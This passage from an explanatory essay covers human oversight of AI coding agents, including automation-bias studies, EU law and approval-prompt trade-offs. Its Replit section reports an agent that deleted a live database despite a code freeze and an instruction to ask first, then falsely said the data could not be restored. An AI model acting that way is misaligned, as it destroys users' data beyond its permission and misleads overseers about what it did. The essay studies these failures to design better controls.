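Some obvious remedies for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, have limited effects. In a follow-up study from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong recommendations and missed unannounced events as often as individuals did. Training people about the bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. But in another of their experiments, people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

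The participants were mostly students in simulators, and the automation was much simpler than a coding agent. However, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found similar problems in experts and concluded that practice alone doesn't remove them. A more important difference is that a pilot has to react within seconds, while a programmer can usually leave an agent's change unused until someone has tested it.

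People who approve agent actions may need independent information as much as they need time. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1980 false alarm in which computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. If a permission prompt shows only the agent's description of a command, the user has nothing to check that description against.

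### The deletion of a production database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. According to his posts at the time, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. On the ninth day of the project, the agent ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies.

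The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried to restore it anyway, and it worked.

The table shows how different kinds of oversight would probably have fared.

| Oversight | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A written instruction to ask first | No, because Lemkin had given one |
| Watching and interrupting | Probably not, because such a command can finish in seconds |
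| Software that pauses before every action | Possibly, if Lemkin had noticed this prompt among many others |
| Software that pauses only before changes to live data | Probably, because any such request during a freeze would look wrong |
| No access to the live database | Yes |
| A working backup | No, but it limited the damage |

Lemkin had already told the agent to get approval, but that requirement depended on the agent following it. Microsoft's rule that a model should fail its task rather than violate the code has a similar weakness. Training may make a model follow a rule more reliably than a chat instruction does, but the model still has to recognise that the rule applies. Software that withholds the database password works regardless of what the model does.

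Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, easier restoration, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code. The first two changes require almost no human attention. But an agent can still do harm within its permitted access, and some jobs, such as repairing a live database, require the access that makes them dangerous.

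### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for signs that something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
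- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button

The Article is closer to Anthropic's position than to mandatory approval, because it generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they consent to each step. The main exception covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although some uses in policing and border control can be exempt. Separate verification requires more than a second person at the same screen, which matters because Skitka and colleagues found no benefit from a second crew member.

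A system is high-risk if it is used in one of the areas the Act lists, such as hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing and migration, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Systems in the listed areas can be exempt if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but a general coding agent normally would not, so Article 14 would not have applied to Replit's agent.

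The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed areas and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies that use high-risk systems will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hennis points out that a voluntary code such as Microsoft's doesn't change these legal duties.

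Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a general right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, including explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the computer's answer.

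Legal requirements for human oversight can also fail in practice. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Requiring a human supervisor can then make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the supervisor.

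### Asking only about risky actions

A compromise is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do serious harm. A short calculation shows why this can be safer than asking about everything. Let r be the share of dangerous actions that a rule sends to a person, and d the share of those that the person rejects. The share of dangerous actions stopped is:

r × d

The first column of figures below is invented. The second uses the rejection rates from Anthropic's test (17% early in a session, 5% after many prompts) and from the experiment on permission policies (60%).

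| Rule | Dangerous actions sent to a person | Rejected by the person | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Ask rarely, with a poor rule | 30% | 17% | 5% |
| Ask rarely, with a good rule | 90% | 17% | 15% |
| Ask rarely, with a good rule and a more careful person | 90% | 60% | 54% |

In this example, asking for approval only when a rule flags an action stops at least as many dangerous actions as asking about every action, even when the rule misses 70% of the dangerous ones. But if the person would reject 60% of the dangerous actions they were shown, however many prompts they saw, asking about every action would stop the most. The case for selective approval therefore depends on how quickly the person's attention fades as prompts increase.

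Selective approval may also help reviewers pay attention, because a larger share of the prompts they see would involve dangerous actions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Someone still has to decide which actions count as risky, and whether an action can be undone is only part of the answer.

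| Action | Reversible? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a meeting reminder | No | Very small |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Yes | Small |
| Cutting an online shop's prices by 90% | The prices are, but perhaps not the sales | Large |
| Sending a customer list to a stranger | No | Large |

An action's risk also depends on context. The command that did the damage at Replit might have been harmless on a test database. The agent also wrongly claimed that the data was lost, so a rule cannot safely rely on an agent's own judgement of what is reversible.

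A model can estimate risk, but its ratings may not match those of the people affected. In its autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude score tool calls for risk from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores for similar actions. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, putting fixes on live websites 3.6 and trading cryptocurrency for profit 2.2. Someone whose savings were at stake might well rate the cryptocurrency trading higher. Anthropic treats the scores only as rough comparisons.

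Users know their own situation best, but many have written permission rules so broad that they allow almost anything. The company that makes the agent can learn from failures across many customers, but it doesn't know which of a customer's databases matters most, and it benefits commercially from fewer approval prompts. Lawmakers can set broad categories of actions that require approval, but they can't foresee every command.

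For agents at work, the employer is probably best placed to draw up the list, since it knows its systems and bears much of the harm from a mistake. Microsoft's draft would support this, because it ranks the policies of the organisation deploying a model above users' preferences. A company could require approval for every payment over £1,000, and an employee could not tell the model to ignore it. Software outside the model should also enforce the limit, since a written instruction wasn't enough in Lemkin's case.

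Even a good list can miss harm that builds up over many small actions, because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. With a £1,000 approval threshold, an agent could make 50 payments of £990 and spend £49,500 without asking anyone. A limit on total spending would stop it much earlier, and so could Microsoft's stopping condition if the company set it as an amount of money.
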